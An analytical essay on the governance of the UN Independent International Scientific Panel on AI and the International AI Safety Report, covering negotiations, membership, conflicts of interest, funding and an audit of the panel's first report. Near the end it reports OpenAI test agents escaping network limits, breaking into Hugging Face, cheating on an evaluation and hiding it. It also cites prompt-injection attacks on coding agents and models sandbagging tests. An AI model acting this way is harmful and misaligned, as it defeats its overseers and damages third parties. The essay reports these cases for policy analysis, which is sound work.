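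The report also depends on Britain, which commissioned it, houses most of the secretariat and holds the copyright. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models itself, and Bengio sits on its advisory board. The rules call for an open process but make an exception for government confidentiality and security classification. British officials are close enough to the work that other governments could reasonably ask whether they have influenced a finding, though none of this shows that they have.

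Bengio wrote in the 2025 edition that the British government had agreed to the scientists' complete independence. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) page states that neither government nor industry influenced the content, though a government is not the best source on whether it interfered. The chair's control of the text and Mila's share of the secretariat, which puts some of the staff outside Britain, protect the report's independence better than these assurances do.

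Britain has said that it will provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a suitable long-term international home, and in February 2026 most of the staff were still at its institute. Relying on one willing government means that the Safety Report, unlike the IPCC, doesn't need 195 countries to agree on its budget. But no other country has promised to take over if a future British government loses interest. The open licence would let anyone republish the existing reports, but a new one would need another funder.

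## How the UN panel was set up

The UN panel has a mandate from the whole General Assembly, whereas the Safety Report depends on one willing government. The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote in August 2025, after seven months of talks. The resolution is only four pages long and much of it concerns the Global Dialogue, so it leaves many decisions about the panel to the panel's members, the Secretary-General and donors.

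### The terms of the resolution

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years "in their personal capacity", so they do not represent an employer or a government. All 40 terms end on 11 February 2029. The resolution has no rule on reappointment or on staggering the terms, so the panel could lose all its experienced members at once.

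No more than two members can share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. According to the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, the 40 members have 37 nationalities, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. Princeton and ETH Zurich also have two members each. However, eight members hold posts at universities in the United States, and only two of them are listed as American. The members from Senegal, Iran and Saint Kitts and Nevis, for example, work at Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and Washington University in St. Louis, respectively. They may know their home countries very well, but the panel is less geographically spread out than its list of nationalities suggests.

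Candidates must disclose all conflicts of interest when they apply, and members must continue to disclose them after their appointment. The resolution does not specify who examines the disclosures, whether the public can see them, or when a member with a conflict must stand aside.

The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and can elect up to three vice-chairs. They chose Bengio, from Canada, and Ressa, from the Philippines, as co-chairs. The panel can form working groups and consult outside experts informally. It must give governments one "summary report" a year, which it presents at the Global Dialogue, and its co-chairs meet the General Assembly up to twice a year to give updates and hear views. A government can suggest a subject for a thematic brief but cannot order or block one.

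The panel's work must stay outside the military domain. This limit is hard to apply to AI because the same general-purpose model can find weaknesses in software for a criminal, a security company or an army. The panel can review research on what such a model can do, but not on how armed forces use it. Governments that want an international assessment of military AI will need another body.

The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to arrange support for the panel "within existing resources", which in UN budgeting means without new funds. It also encouraged governments, companies, foundations and others to donate.

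The Assembly can decide on the future of these terms when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that opens in September 2027, well before the members finish serving. The resolution sets no expiry date, so the panel would presumably continue if governments decided nothing. But its members will publish their first full yearly report knowing that governments will soon discuss whether and how the panel should continue.

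### What governments changed between drafts

Early plans gave the panel a larger role and governments more control over it. An elements paper of February 2025 would have let the panel initiate research on gaps in countries' capacity, according to CADE's *Elements Paper for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. The first full draft followed on 19 March. It split the panel into an Expert Committee of 20, appointed by the Secretary-General, and an Advisory Committee of 40, elected by the General Assembly, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The experts would choose the research areas and oversee all the panel's publications, and the advisers would contribute.

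That draft also had the panel "undertaking analysis" and identifying biases in AI models. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) objected that this was unclear and asked for an explicit statement that the panel would do no new research. The next draft, in May, referred to "synthesising and analysing existing research", and the final text uses nearly the same words. This sequence does not prove that business lobbying caused the change, and others had argued for a synthesis-only panel since 2023. But companies had an obvious interest in it, because a panel that reviews existing research is less likely to embarrass them than one that looks for biases in their models.

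The May draft dropped the two committees and proposed a single panel of 40. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* explains that a separate 20-seat appointment committee would choose the panel's members. Governments would nominate and elect people to half of the committee's seats, and the Secretary-General would fill the other half. The draft also proposed a "Plenary on AI", a new part of the General Assembly that would meet twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give the panel input. This would have been a weaker version of the plenaries at the IPCC and IPBES.

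Both the appointment committee and the plenary were gone by 4 June, less than three weeks later. From then on governments bargained over smaller points, as a comparison of that draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, with the two later United Nations drafts and the final text shows:

| Subject | 4 June 2025 | 24 June | 17 July | Final text, 26 August |
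| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure of interests | Voluntary | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Nominations by governments | Secretary-General must consider them | Must consider them | No mention | Must consider them |
| Limit of two members | None | Per nationality | Per affiliation | Per nationality or affiliation |
| UN employees | Can serve | Cannot serve | Cannot serve | Cannot serve |
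| Updates to the General Assembly | One a year | Up to two | Up to two | Up to two |
| Donations | No duty to make them public | Public | Public | Public |
| Review in 2027 | Certain | Assembly "may" decide on continuation | "May" | "May" |

Several of these changes made the panel more independent. In April, civil society groups had asked for safeguards against both "corporate capture" and "state dominance", including disclosure that continued after appointment (ARTICLE 19, *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution*, 2025). They got the disclosure but did not get the appointment committee back. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* had welcomed the committee as an important improvement and called the June draft that removed it "a clear regression".

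The United Nations draft of 17 July replaced government nominations with an instruction that the Secretary-General consider candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. By late August, the nominations were back, alongside that instruction. The limit on nationality was removed and restored in the same way. The drafts don't record who asked for each change, but negotiators seem to have settled both disputes by keeping what each side wanted.

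Governments also scaled back the planned outcome of the Global Dialogue. The late June draft provided for a separate General Assembly resolution on AI governance, and the July draft provided for negotiations on a declaration. Under the final text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will only hold consultations to reach "common understandings" on priorities. The panel's findings will therefore be discussed, but no government has promised to negotiate an agreement based on them.

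### Who the panel should be independent from

Developing countries wanted a link between governments and the panel, but richer countries opposed it. In one possible form of this link, set out in the May draft, the plenary would have discussed the panel's work twice a year and elected people who helped choose its members, but it would not have approved the reports.

Developing countries had good reasons to want a regular meeting with the power to give the panel input. Most of them use AI systems that they did not build and cannot inspect, as Ressa acknowledged when the co-chairs briefed the General Assembly in June 2026. The meeting would let them object if the panel neglected their problems, which could happen unintentionally because most of the research comes from rich countries. The danger was that the strongest governments would use the same meeting to influence the panel. A country that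 wanted less attention on government surveillance, for example, could press for that twice a year, and scientists who hoped for reappointment would have a reason to go along.

The richer countries got most of what they wanted. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, the European Union stressed the panel's scientific independence. The developing countries' bloc, the Group of 77 and China, said it had shown "considerable flexibility" but warned that this did not mean it had given up its priorities, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The only remaining parts of the link are the Secretary-General's duty to consider government nominations and the twice-yearly conversation with the co-chairs.

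Removing the plenary and the appointment committee gave most of the power to choose members to the Secretary-General, not to scientists. Governments wanted to protect the panel from influences including the UN's own offices, as Oweke writes for the Council on Foreign Relations. Several of these offices work on AI and compete for donors and mandates, and some lobby governments to support their own role. Governments also widely agreed on protecting the panel from large technology companies, which fund much of the research it has to review.

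### The appointment of the members

The call for candidates was open from 25 September to 31 October 2025. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Secretariat's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) then reviewed more than 2,600 applicants, according to *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The criteria included expertise, a mix of disciplines, and regional and gender balance. Secretary-General António Guterres announced 40 names on 4 February 2026. The UN's list of members does not show which ones governments had nominated.

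Governments had eight days to consider the proposed members before the General Assembly met on 12 February. The Assembly would probably have appointed them without a vote, but the United States asked for one. In the vote, 117 countries were in favour, the United States and Paraguay were against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote. Newsday reported that America's European allies voted in favour.

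The American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, she urged the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

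The panel has no power to regulate anything, so that part of the objection fits it poorly. It fits the Global Dialogue a little better, because the Dialogue's co-chairs will seek common understandings on governance, but those are not binding either. The United States had also let the resolution through six months earlier without asking for a vote. It was willing to stand alone at that meeting, since it called for a vote on a text about the UN's cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against.

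Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, became members despite their government's vote. Because members are appointed in a personal capacity, a government that rejects the panel can't simply recall its nationals. It can still make the work harder, for instance by withholding money or discouraging its companies from sharing data.

Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Its representative said that he had close links to Russian institutions, "including managing a leading State-owned bank". That somewhat overstates his job, since according to his UN biography he is managing director of "human-centric AI" at the bank, Sberbank, and chair of Russia's national AI ethics commission. The concern about a conflict of interest is still fair. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not oppose him without withholding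 its support from the other 39. The UN's account of the meeting does not include Paraguay's or Tunisia's reasons for their votes.

Britain voted in favour but asked the new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

### Rules of procedure

Britain had to ask because the resolution contains no such rules and doesn't set out how the panel should make them. At the IPCC and IPBES, member governments decide the procedures. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the UN panel and settled for a vague text. The panel's members had to invent their working methods while writing their first report.

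Bengio told the General Assembly on 19 June 2026 how the panel had organised its work, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The panel chose seven themes and set up a working group for each, and members ranked the groups they wanted to join. Members could also read other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A volunteer in each group kept the work on schedule but had no extra say over the content. The whole panel met every week. After its first in-person meeting, in Madrid in April, it formed a small editorial group to make urgent decisions, with at least one volunteer from each working group. Most members had two or three meetings a week.

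These are sensible arrangements for 40 people who had just met and had four months to produce a report. They also support the argument for letting the panel organise itself. It could set up the editorial group within weeks of seeing the need for one, whereas the IPCC's governments took almost two years to complete the reforms that followed the 2010 review.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not define how many members must agree for its report to have their "broad consensus", or what happens to the views of those who disagree. Ressa told the Assembly that needing 40 scientists to agree pushes a text towards the centre, so governments would be getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". If that is right, the members discussed more worrying conclusions that were left out of the report, and governments cannot tell what they were or how many members supported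 them.

A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden wrote in Tech Policy Press, asking the panel to publish its threshold for consensus, its treatment of minority views and its responses to expert feedback. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.

Written rules would not require government control. The European Union's scientific panel on AI helps enforce the EU's AI law. Under the European Union's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), the panel's members adopt their own rules by simple majority, including rules on voting, and review them at least every two years. They need their secretariat's agreement. The UN panel would do well to leave out that requirement, but it could copy the rest almost unchanged.

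The UN panel does not appear to have published any rules of procedure since. The main menu of its UN-hosted website links to the report, the members, a timeline, an FAQ and a resources page, but has no entry for procedures or members' interests. Lack of time was a good excuse in July 2026, but it will not be one for the 2027 report.

### Members who work for technology companies

Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies, some of which have faced accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. The UN's biographies list Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. The limit of two members per affiliation does not cap the total number from industry, because it applies to each company separately, so twenty companies could in theory fill the whole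 panel.

The case for including them is that companies know things about AI that outsiders don't. A member who has worked on a large model can tell colleagues when a published test result looks implausible. Four people out of 40 cannot push through a finding that the others reject, and all four must disclose their interests.

But on a panel that works by consensus, it is easier to remove a sentence than to add one. A few firm objections might soften a finding, particularly in a working group, which would have about six members if everyone joined only one. None of this is evidence that any of the four has weakened a finding this way, and their jobs differ a good deal. Abebe Tadesse runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya that works with governments and charities, while Savarese is the chief scientist of a company that sells AI agents, which the panel has to report on.

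Counting only these four also understates the problem. Other members include a co-founder of the AI company Multiverse Computing, a partner in an AI services firm, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business and Neznamov of Sberbank. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy for the Japanese government, so his possible conflict is political. A university professor may also have research funding from a company, which a short biography would not show.

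The European Union (2025) is stricter, and states that the experts on its panel should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. That suits a body that helps to enforce the law against those providers. The same rule would exclude the four from the UN panel, along with several founders of small firms in countries that have few AI experts.

Disclosure and recusal would suit a panel that only reviews research better, but outsiders cannot currently check either. The biographies contain no declarations of interest, and the panel does not appear to have published any elsewhere. The FAQ of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the duty to disclose as a safeguard but does not explain what happens after a disclosure.

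According to the Umeå researchers, the European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration of interests in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The researchers recommend that the UN panel use a searchable database and have a committee that can require members to recuse themselves. Their recommendation seems right. The IPCC can rely more on a confidential system because it publishes review comments and the authors' replies.

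### The secretariat

The March 2025 draft named ODET, the ITU and UNESCO as sources of staff for the panel. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reports that the June draft removed all three names and left the matter to the Secretary-General. Oweke writes that member states were unwilling to give the job to ODET and wanted the panel to draw on the wider group of UN bodies that work on AI. The final resolution refers to that group by name.

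Governments had taken ODET, the ITU and UNESCO out of the text, but ODET and its head, Amandeep Gill, coordinate the panel's secretariat, which includes staff from the ITU and UNESCO. The same three bodies reviewed the candidates for the panel.

This arrangement complied with the resolution, which required the Secretary-General to use capacities from across the UN system within existing resources. These three had staff who knew the subject. Somebody has to organise meetings for 40 people across time zones, and a new independent office would have needed money the Assembly had not provided. According to the panel's FAQ, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the disclaimer in the first report gives the panel full discretion over the report's contents.

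The FAQ also gives the secretariat a role in "other substantive support as requested by the Panel". According to Oweke, governments had meant to limit the UN to administration and logistics. Substantive support could mean searching for studies, summarising them or preparing first drafts, and members with full-time jobs elsewhere will be tempted to ask for all of it. Whoever first selects the studies has much influence over a review, even if the experts approve every sentence afterwards. ODET also has its own policies to promote, so the Umeå researchers want a formal separation between the secretariat and the science. Without that separation, the panel could state in each report which tasks the staff carried out.

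### Donors

Because the Assembly provided no new funds, the panel relies on donations for part of its work. The first report lists four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology industry. Spain, which had co-led the negotiations on the resolution, also offered to host the panel's first in-person meeting, which took place in Madrid. In June, Bengio asked governments to keep paying for such meetings, which he called vital.

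This leaves the panel's work dependent on what donors choose to support. A government could pay for a meeting on a subject it cares about, or stop paying after a report it dislikes. The resolution also encourages private-sector donations and makes no exception for companies whose products the panel assesses, though none of the four donors so far is an AI company.

A budget that all governments had to agree on would not necessarily be safer. The IPCC's governments, for example, have needed an extra session to settle a budget after failing to agree at a regular meeting. When the panel is funded by gifts, no single government can cut off all the money, and a country that voted against the panel cannot stop others from funding it. The Umeå researchers suggest pooling the contributions, so that no donor's money goes to a particular report or meeting. This would keep most of the advantage of gifts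 while removing donors' most direct form of influence. The panel would still need several donors willing to give up control over how it spends their money.

The researchers also point out that the first report names the donors but doesn't give the amounts, any conditions, or the split between cash and in-kind help. They don't claim that any donor influenced the contents. Tech Policy Press, which published their article, has itself received money from the Omidyar Network and discloses this in a note under the article. The panel could easily publish a note with the sums and conditions, and the resolution's request for contributions "that are made public in the interest of full transparency" arguably calls for one already.

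## The UN panel's first report, July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI started work in March 2026 with no rules of procedure, little money and a fixed deadline. Its members first met online on 3 March, when Guterres told them that the world was looking to them for clarity (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). They met in person once, for three days in Madrid. The Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, opened that meeting on 22 April with a call for AI "governed by common rules for all" (La Moncloa, *UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, 2026). The members did the rest of their work in more than 60 online meetings. The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, with 58 pages that include nine of references.

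### How the panel wrote it

The report presents its findings twice, first under broad claims, such as the claim that only a handful of companies and countries can train frontier models, and then under seven subject areas: AI science; uses in health, education and farming; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture and child safety; and governance. Many findings appear in both parts, sometimes in nearly the same words, which suggests that the panel ran out of time to merge its working groups' drafts.

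The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists three people from United Nations University as "editing and drafting support" for its report. According to a note, they answered to the panel on the substance of the text and to the university only on administrative matters, to protect the panel's independence. The report also lists nine rapporteurs from UNESCO, the ITU, the UN human rights office and two other UN bodies. The note doesn't mention them, and the panel doesn't explain what they did.

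Some passages in the report favour the UN itself. The panel calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for a permanent dialogue between AI developers, governments and scientists, and says that a global AI fund proposed by the Secretary-General may help poorer countries. The panel gives no reference for either statement. Its members may well believe both, but a reader can't tell whether the ideas came from scientists or UN officials.

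The report describes no outside review, lists no reviewers, and presents wider consultation as a future step. The FAQ of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI allows members to consult outside experts informally, and some may have done so. By contrast, the Safety Report names its reviewers, and the IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments. The IPCC's eight weeks for a first expert review would have taken nearly half of the panel's 17 weeks, but even a two-week review by 20 specialists would probably have caught many of the errors described below. The next annual report is due at the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, which leaves enough time for a proper review.

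The panel also doesn't state a literature cut-off. The newest dated reference is a news story from 1 June 2026, so some evidence was only a month old at publication. That lag is much shorter than the IPCC's, but readers can't tell whether the panel considered a study from late May.

Under the panel's "broad consensus" rule, no member has to endorse every point. The disclaimer describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". The panel says its mandate is to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus. It reports disputes among economists and among election experts, but none among its own members. Ressa's remarks to the General Assembly suggest that members did disagree.

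### What the panel found

The panel assesses AI capabilities partly with an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from about 40 benchmarks. The best score rose by 8.1 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year after that. But tests are becoming less informative, for the reasons the Safety Report gave and because models score almost perfectly on a growing number of them.

The panel finds the clearest benefits where AI does one well-defined job and people are ready to act on the result. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The screening prevented blindness because a network of clinics already existed to treat the patients it identified.

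A randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye shows how much a tool's design can matter. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on maths practice problems than students without AI, and those with a tutoring version, which gave hints instead of answers, did 127% better. A ministry that looked only at these scores would have concluded that both tools worked, but students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed in a later assessment. The tutoring version reduced this harm.

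The panel gives its strongest warnings about AI agents. In one study, researchers planted instructions in the documents and code that popular programming agents consult. Up to 84% of these attacks made an agent carry out harmful commands. The panel writes that rules for software that a person checks at each step do not fit systems that act on their own.

Other findings concern people with less protection. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. In Tigrinya, a language with seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The report also found that governments and companies use more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, but rarely measure whether they work.

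### Seven gaps in the evidence

The panel then lists seven areas where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions":

| Area | What the panel cannot yet conclude |
| --- | --- |
| Productivity | Whether gains on single tasks will add up to gains for whole economies |
| Jobs | What shape the effects on the labour market will take |
| Chemical and biological misuse | How large the risk from non-state groups is, and when it could lead to a deliberate pandemic |
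| Environment | How much energy, water and minerals AI uses over its whole life cycle, because nobody measures this in a standard way |
| Supply chain | What the full effects are, from mining to the disposal of hardware |
| Governance | Whether existing rules and voluntary codes work in practice |
| Individuals and society | How people's use of AI adds up over time, and how it affects trust, civic life and social cohesion |

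This is probably the most useful page in the report. A research funder could use it to choose projects, and a government could use it to question anyone who claims certainty on these subjects. On productivity, for example, the panel cites one estimate that AI will add under 1% to economy-wide productivity over ten years, and a scenario of full automation in which output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. (On jobs, it has the conflicting American and Danish studies.)

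Closing the gaps would take different kinds of work. Economists will learn more about jobs over time if statistical offices collect the right data. The public will learn how much electricity and water a company uses for its models only if the company reports it or a government requires it to. The panel could have made its list more useful by naming who holds the missing data in each case.

The panel calls its seven areas examples, but they leave out loss of control over AI agents, which belongs on the list at least as much as the supply chain does. Elsewhere the panel writes that this risk "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot manage it. That paragraph has no references. Evidence supports parts of it, including laboratory studies that the panel cites elsewhere, but nobody has measured the overall risk.

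Some findings also sound too certain, given the gaps the panel lists. The panel writes that AI-driven disinformation "is undermining a trustworthy information ecosystem", with adverse consequences for democracy. Yet under its seventh gap, it writes that the path from individual conversations with AI to effects on society "remains poorly understood". The panel also mentions documented cases of deepfakes "heavily" influencing elections, but in a later box it notes that experts disagree about the cases and concludes only that they "may point to a recurring pattern".

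### No scale of confidence

Calibrated language would have made these contradictions easier to spot, but the panel didn't use any. It uses "may", "can" and "likely" throughout without defining them or linking them to the strength of the evidence. In the executive summary, for example, the panel reports that AI "may have reduced workloads by roughly 60%" for researchers screening scientific literature, citing a single article in the *Journal of Dentistry*. An IPCC author would have had to rate the evidence as limited, so a minister would know not to base a research budget on the figure.

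Readers can also drop a caution that is only a word or two long. The panel wrote that *if* the present rate of improvement continues, AI agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. UN News' *‘The science is here’* summarised this finding without the condition, which turned a projection into a plain prediction. Editors might also have dropped a label such as "medium confidence", but it would have given them a second reminder of the uncertainty.

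The panel handled uncertainty better in some places. It reports that agents outperformed human experts on a test of AI research skills when tasks took up to two hours, but succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. It notes that models have improved since then, so the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". Readers can therefore see which way the figures are likely to be wrong, which is particularly helpful because newer models soon overtake published results.

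The four terms IPBES uses would have been enough for a first report. The panel might have called the finding on AI tutors "established but incomplete", because the few experiments the report cites had similar results, and the effects of disinformation on society "inconclusive". Any arguments over the labels would have shown members where they disagreed.

### An audit of the references

The report has 386 references. Many of them support the text well, but the list also contains errors that affect how far a reader can rely on it. This text's own count sorts the first 50 by type:

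| Type of source | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Peer-reviewed work, including one book chapter and one workshop paper | 15 |
| Preprints and working papers | 13 |
| Company documents | 7 |
| Reports and databases from governments and international bodies | 7 |
| Reports and data from university institutes, non-profit groups and associations | 6 |
| News and magazine articles | 2 |

The count uses the list's description of each source, so an article listed as a preprint counts as a preprint even if a journal has since published it. Another reader might classify two or three entries differently. The first 50 entries are not a random sample, because they mostly support the passages on AI capabilities and on the companies that build frontier models. Fewer than a third are peer-reviewed, which is normal for those subjects.

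Four of the seven company documents are safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The panel cites them to show that developers hold back models that exceed risk limits they set themselves, and a company's own document is the right source for that. Company documents are weaker evidence of what a model can do. The report's box on cyberattacks describes how an Anthropic model found a 27-year-old flaw in a highly secure operating system. Much of that account comes from Anthropic, which benefits if people think its models are powerful. An article by engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gives some support from outside Anthropic.

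At least seven of the 50 references have a panel member among their authors. This is hard to avoid on an expert panel, and excluding members' work would have removed some of the best sources on neglected languages. Two of the seven are the same document, the 2026 Safety Report, listed once from its website and once as a preprint. The UN panel cites the preprint for six claims, including the evidence dilemma and the lack of independent safety testing, so the two reports' agreement on these points doesn't give a government two independent assessments.

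The list contains many more duplicates. References 130 and 131 are the same study of flattery by chatbots, and 115 and 178 are the same study of automated laboratories. One guidance note from the Council of Europe appears four times. In all, at least 40 entries repeat an earlier one, which leaves fewer than 350 different sources. This probably happened because working groups prepared their own lists and nobody had time to combine them. Although the duplicates don't weaken any finding, they make the evidence look broader than it is, since a passage with three references may rest on one study.

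A more serious problem is that some references don't support the claims they are attached to. The panel reports gains from AI tools in schools when teachers were well prepared, but cites a 2017 study of a programme that gave children laptops. It says synthetic media make authentic content harder to recognise, but cites a study of how far coding models memorise their training data. The reference for a statement about how to measure countries' capacity to govern AI is the European Convention on Human Rights, signed in 1950. References 345 and 346 give different authors and titles but the same web address, so at least one must be wrong.

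The most important example is the panel's claim that reliable methods for keeping control over highly autonomous systems "remain underdeveloped". The only support cited is reference 364, *Corrigibility*, a theoretical paper from 2015 on how to build an AI system that would let people correct it or shut it down. It can show that the problem was unsolved in 2015, but not that it remained unsolved in 2026. The executive summary makes the claim stronger (such methods "are lacking") and gives no reference.

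The claim itself is probably right, and the panel could have supported it by citing recent studies from its own list. In those studies, models recognised tests or could deliberately do badly on them, and both abilities make it hard to verify that a model is under control.

Other errors change what a finding means:

- The executive summary states that "over 60% of jobs in 2018 compared to 1945 are new". The chapter on the economy gives roughly 60%, only for the United States, and compares 2018 with 1940.
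- The panel writes that AI developers use AI to generate 75% of their new code. Its source is a blog post by the head of Google, so the figure should not stand for the whole industry.
- It reports that 99% of deepfake videos target women and girls. Elsewhere it makes a similar point about deepfake pornography only, which is probably what it meant.
- It describes a 1,000% surge in the discovery of security flaws in Firefox. Its own figures, from 20 to 30 fixes a month up to 423, give an increase of about 1,300% to 2,000%.

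The first of these is the most likely to spread, because the UN has published the executive summary in six languages but the full report only in English and French. An official who reads Arabic or Chinese but not English or French can't check the summary against the chapter.

One passage on healthcare also shows why outsiders want to see members' declarations of interest. The panel writes that an AI assistant in "a national digital health application" reached 93% accuracy in diagnosis, against 85% for "a comparable foreign solution". It cites a trade magazine article about a product of Sber, the Russian group whose bank employs panel member Andrei Neznamov. The report's text doesn't name the product or the company. A few lines later, the panel cites encouraging results from Kenya, reported in a preprint whose first author is another member, Bilal Mateen.

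Both results may be correct, and nothing in the report indicates that either man wrote the passage. But a trade article about a company's tests is weak evidence for comparing medical tools, and a reader who doesn't look up the reference won't know about the possible conflict. The panel could have named the company and noted each member's connection to it in one sentence.

None of these errors shows that any of the panel's main conclusions is false. The figures on which countries build frontier models come from identifiable datasets, and the experiment in Türkiye appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. But the IPCC's false date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers also got into a report through a bad reference, and it stayed there for almost three years. When a reference doesn't match its claim, a reader can't tell whether the footnote is careless or the claim has no evidence behind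 it. A government should therefore check the references for any of the panel's findings before acting on it.

### Reception in Geneva and elsewhere

The UN sent the report to all 193 member states before the first Global Dialogue, according to The National. The Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July, five days after publication. A large ministry could brief its delegates in that time, but a small one probably could not check any of the report. The United Nations (2026) announced in a press release that more than 30 of the panel's 40 members would attend.

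The press release and the UN's news story both came out on 1 July, so they describe plans for Geneva, not what governments did with the findings. The panel promised to take the Dialogue's outcomes into account in its later work. It also wrote that it was ready for "new tasks as set by Member States". This offers governments more than the resolution does, which lets them suggest subjects to the panel but not assign them.

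UN officials and the co-chairs used stronger language than the report. Guterres told governments, "Do not wait." The head of the panel's secretariat, Amandeep Gill, called the findings "independently verified", but the panel had reviewed other people's research and verified none of it by experiment. Ressa said the risks "to our species" were too high, whereas the text that all 40 members broadly agreed on warns of possible catastrophic outcomes but doesn't discuss human extinction. Deciding how much risk is too high also depends on values, so a non-prescriptive panel should leave that decision to governments.

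The co-chairs are free to hold these views, but most people will learn about the report from such statements rather than by reading its 58 pages. The National, for example, wrote that the report "urged governments" to cooperate and invest, so at least one newspaper took it as advice. In future the co-chairs could say when they are speaking for the panel and when for themselves, as Bengio tries to do with the Safety Report.

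A commentary from China's Fudan University, *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), was published on the day the Dialogue opened. It praised the panel for reaching so much agreement so quickly and for putting the global South at the centre of the discussion, and it treated the list of evidence gaps as a sign of responsible science. It also noted that most of the money came from rich countries, and asked that their support bring shared ownership as well as their agendas. It suggested that later reports cover topics such as export controls on chips, legal liability for harm by AI agents, and what would happen if AI companies' revenues fell short of their enormous investments.

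Fudan's commentary treats the panel's consensus as a strength but does not examine how the members reached it. By contrast, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that how the panel secures and demonstrates its independence is a more fundamental question than what it found. They are right that a reader needs to know this before trusting the panel's judgement on questions where the evidence is thin. However, a fully independent panel with the same deadline and no outside reviewers would have been just as likely to make many of the mistakes in the references.

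## The UN panel's first thematic brief, September 2026

The next yearly report from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due in May 2027. Until then, governments depend on the panel's thematic briefs for its view of anything new. The panel published the first, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. It deals with an incident that summer at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data.

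AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests got around the restrictions on their network access, communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. They also cheated on an evaluation and tried to hide it. No person directed the individual steps. The damage Hugging Face disclosed was limited. According to Scientific American, the intruder reached several credentials and some internal datasets, and the company found no sign of changes to its public models.

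### Seventy days from the break-in to the brief

The OECD's AI incident database entry, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes, but did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that the agents were its own, according to the timeline in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. OpenAI, METR (which measures what AI models can do) and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published detailed reports on 26 August. The UN panel published its brief 26 days after those reports and 70 days after the attack ended.

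For 44 of those 70 days there was no detailed account to review. The panel accounted for less than four weeks of the delay, whereas the IPCC's quickest product, the technical paper, requires at least eight weeks for comments alone. A synthesis-only panel can evidently work fast once somebody has published the evidence. This was a fairly easy case, though, with one event and a few main sources. For a brief on AI and jobs, the panel would have to weigh dozens of studies that disagree.

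The brief was well timed for the UN, coming out the day before world leaders began their General Assembly speeches. The Security Council then discussed AI on 23 September with Bengio present. But the political response had started without the panel. 80,000 Hours lists questions from the US Congress, an industry pledge and a bill to "ban superintelligence". On the day the brief was released, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. They are very unlikely to have had time to use the brief in writing the declaration.

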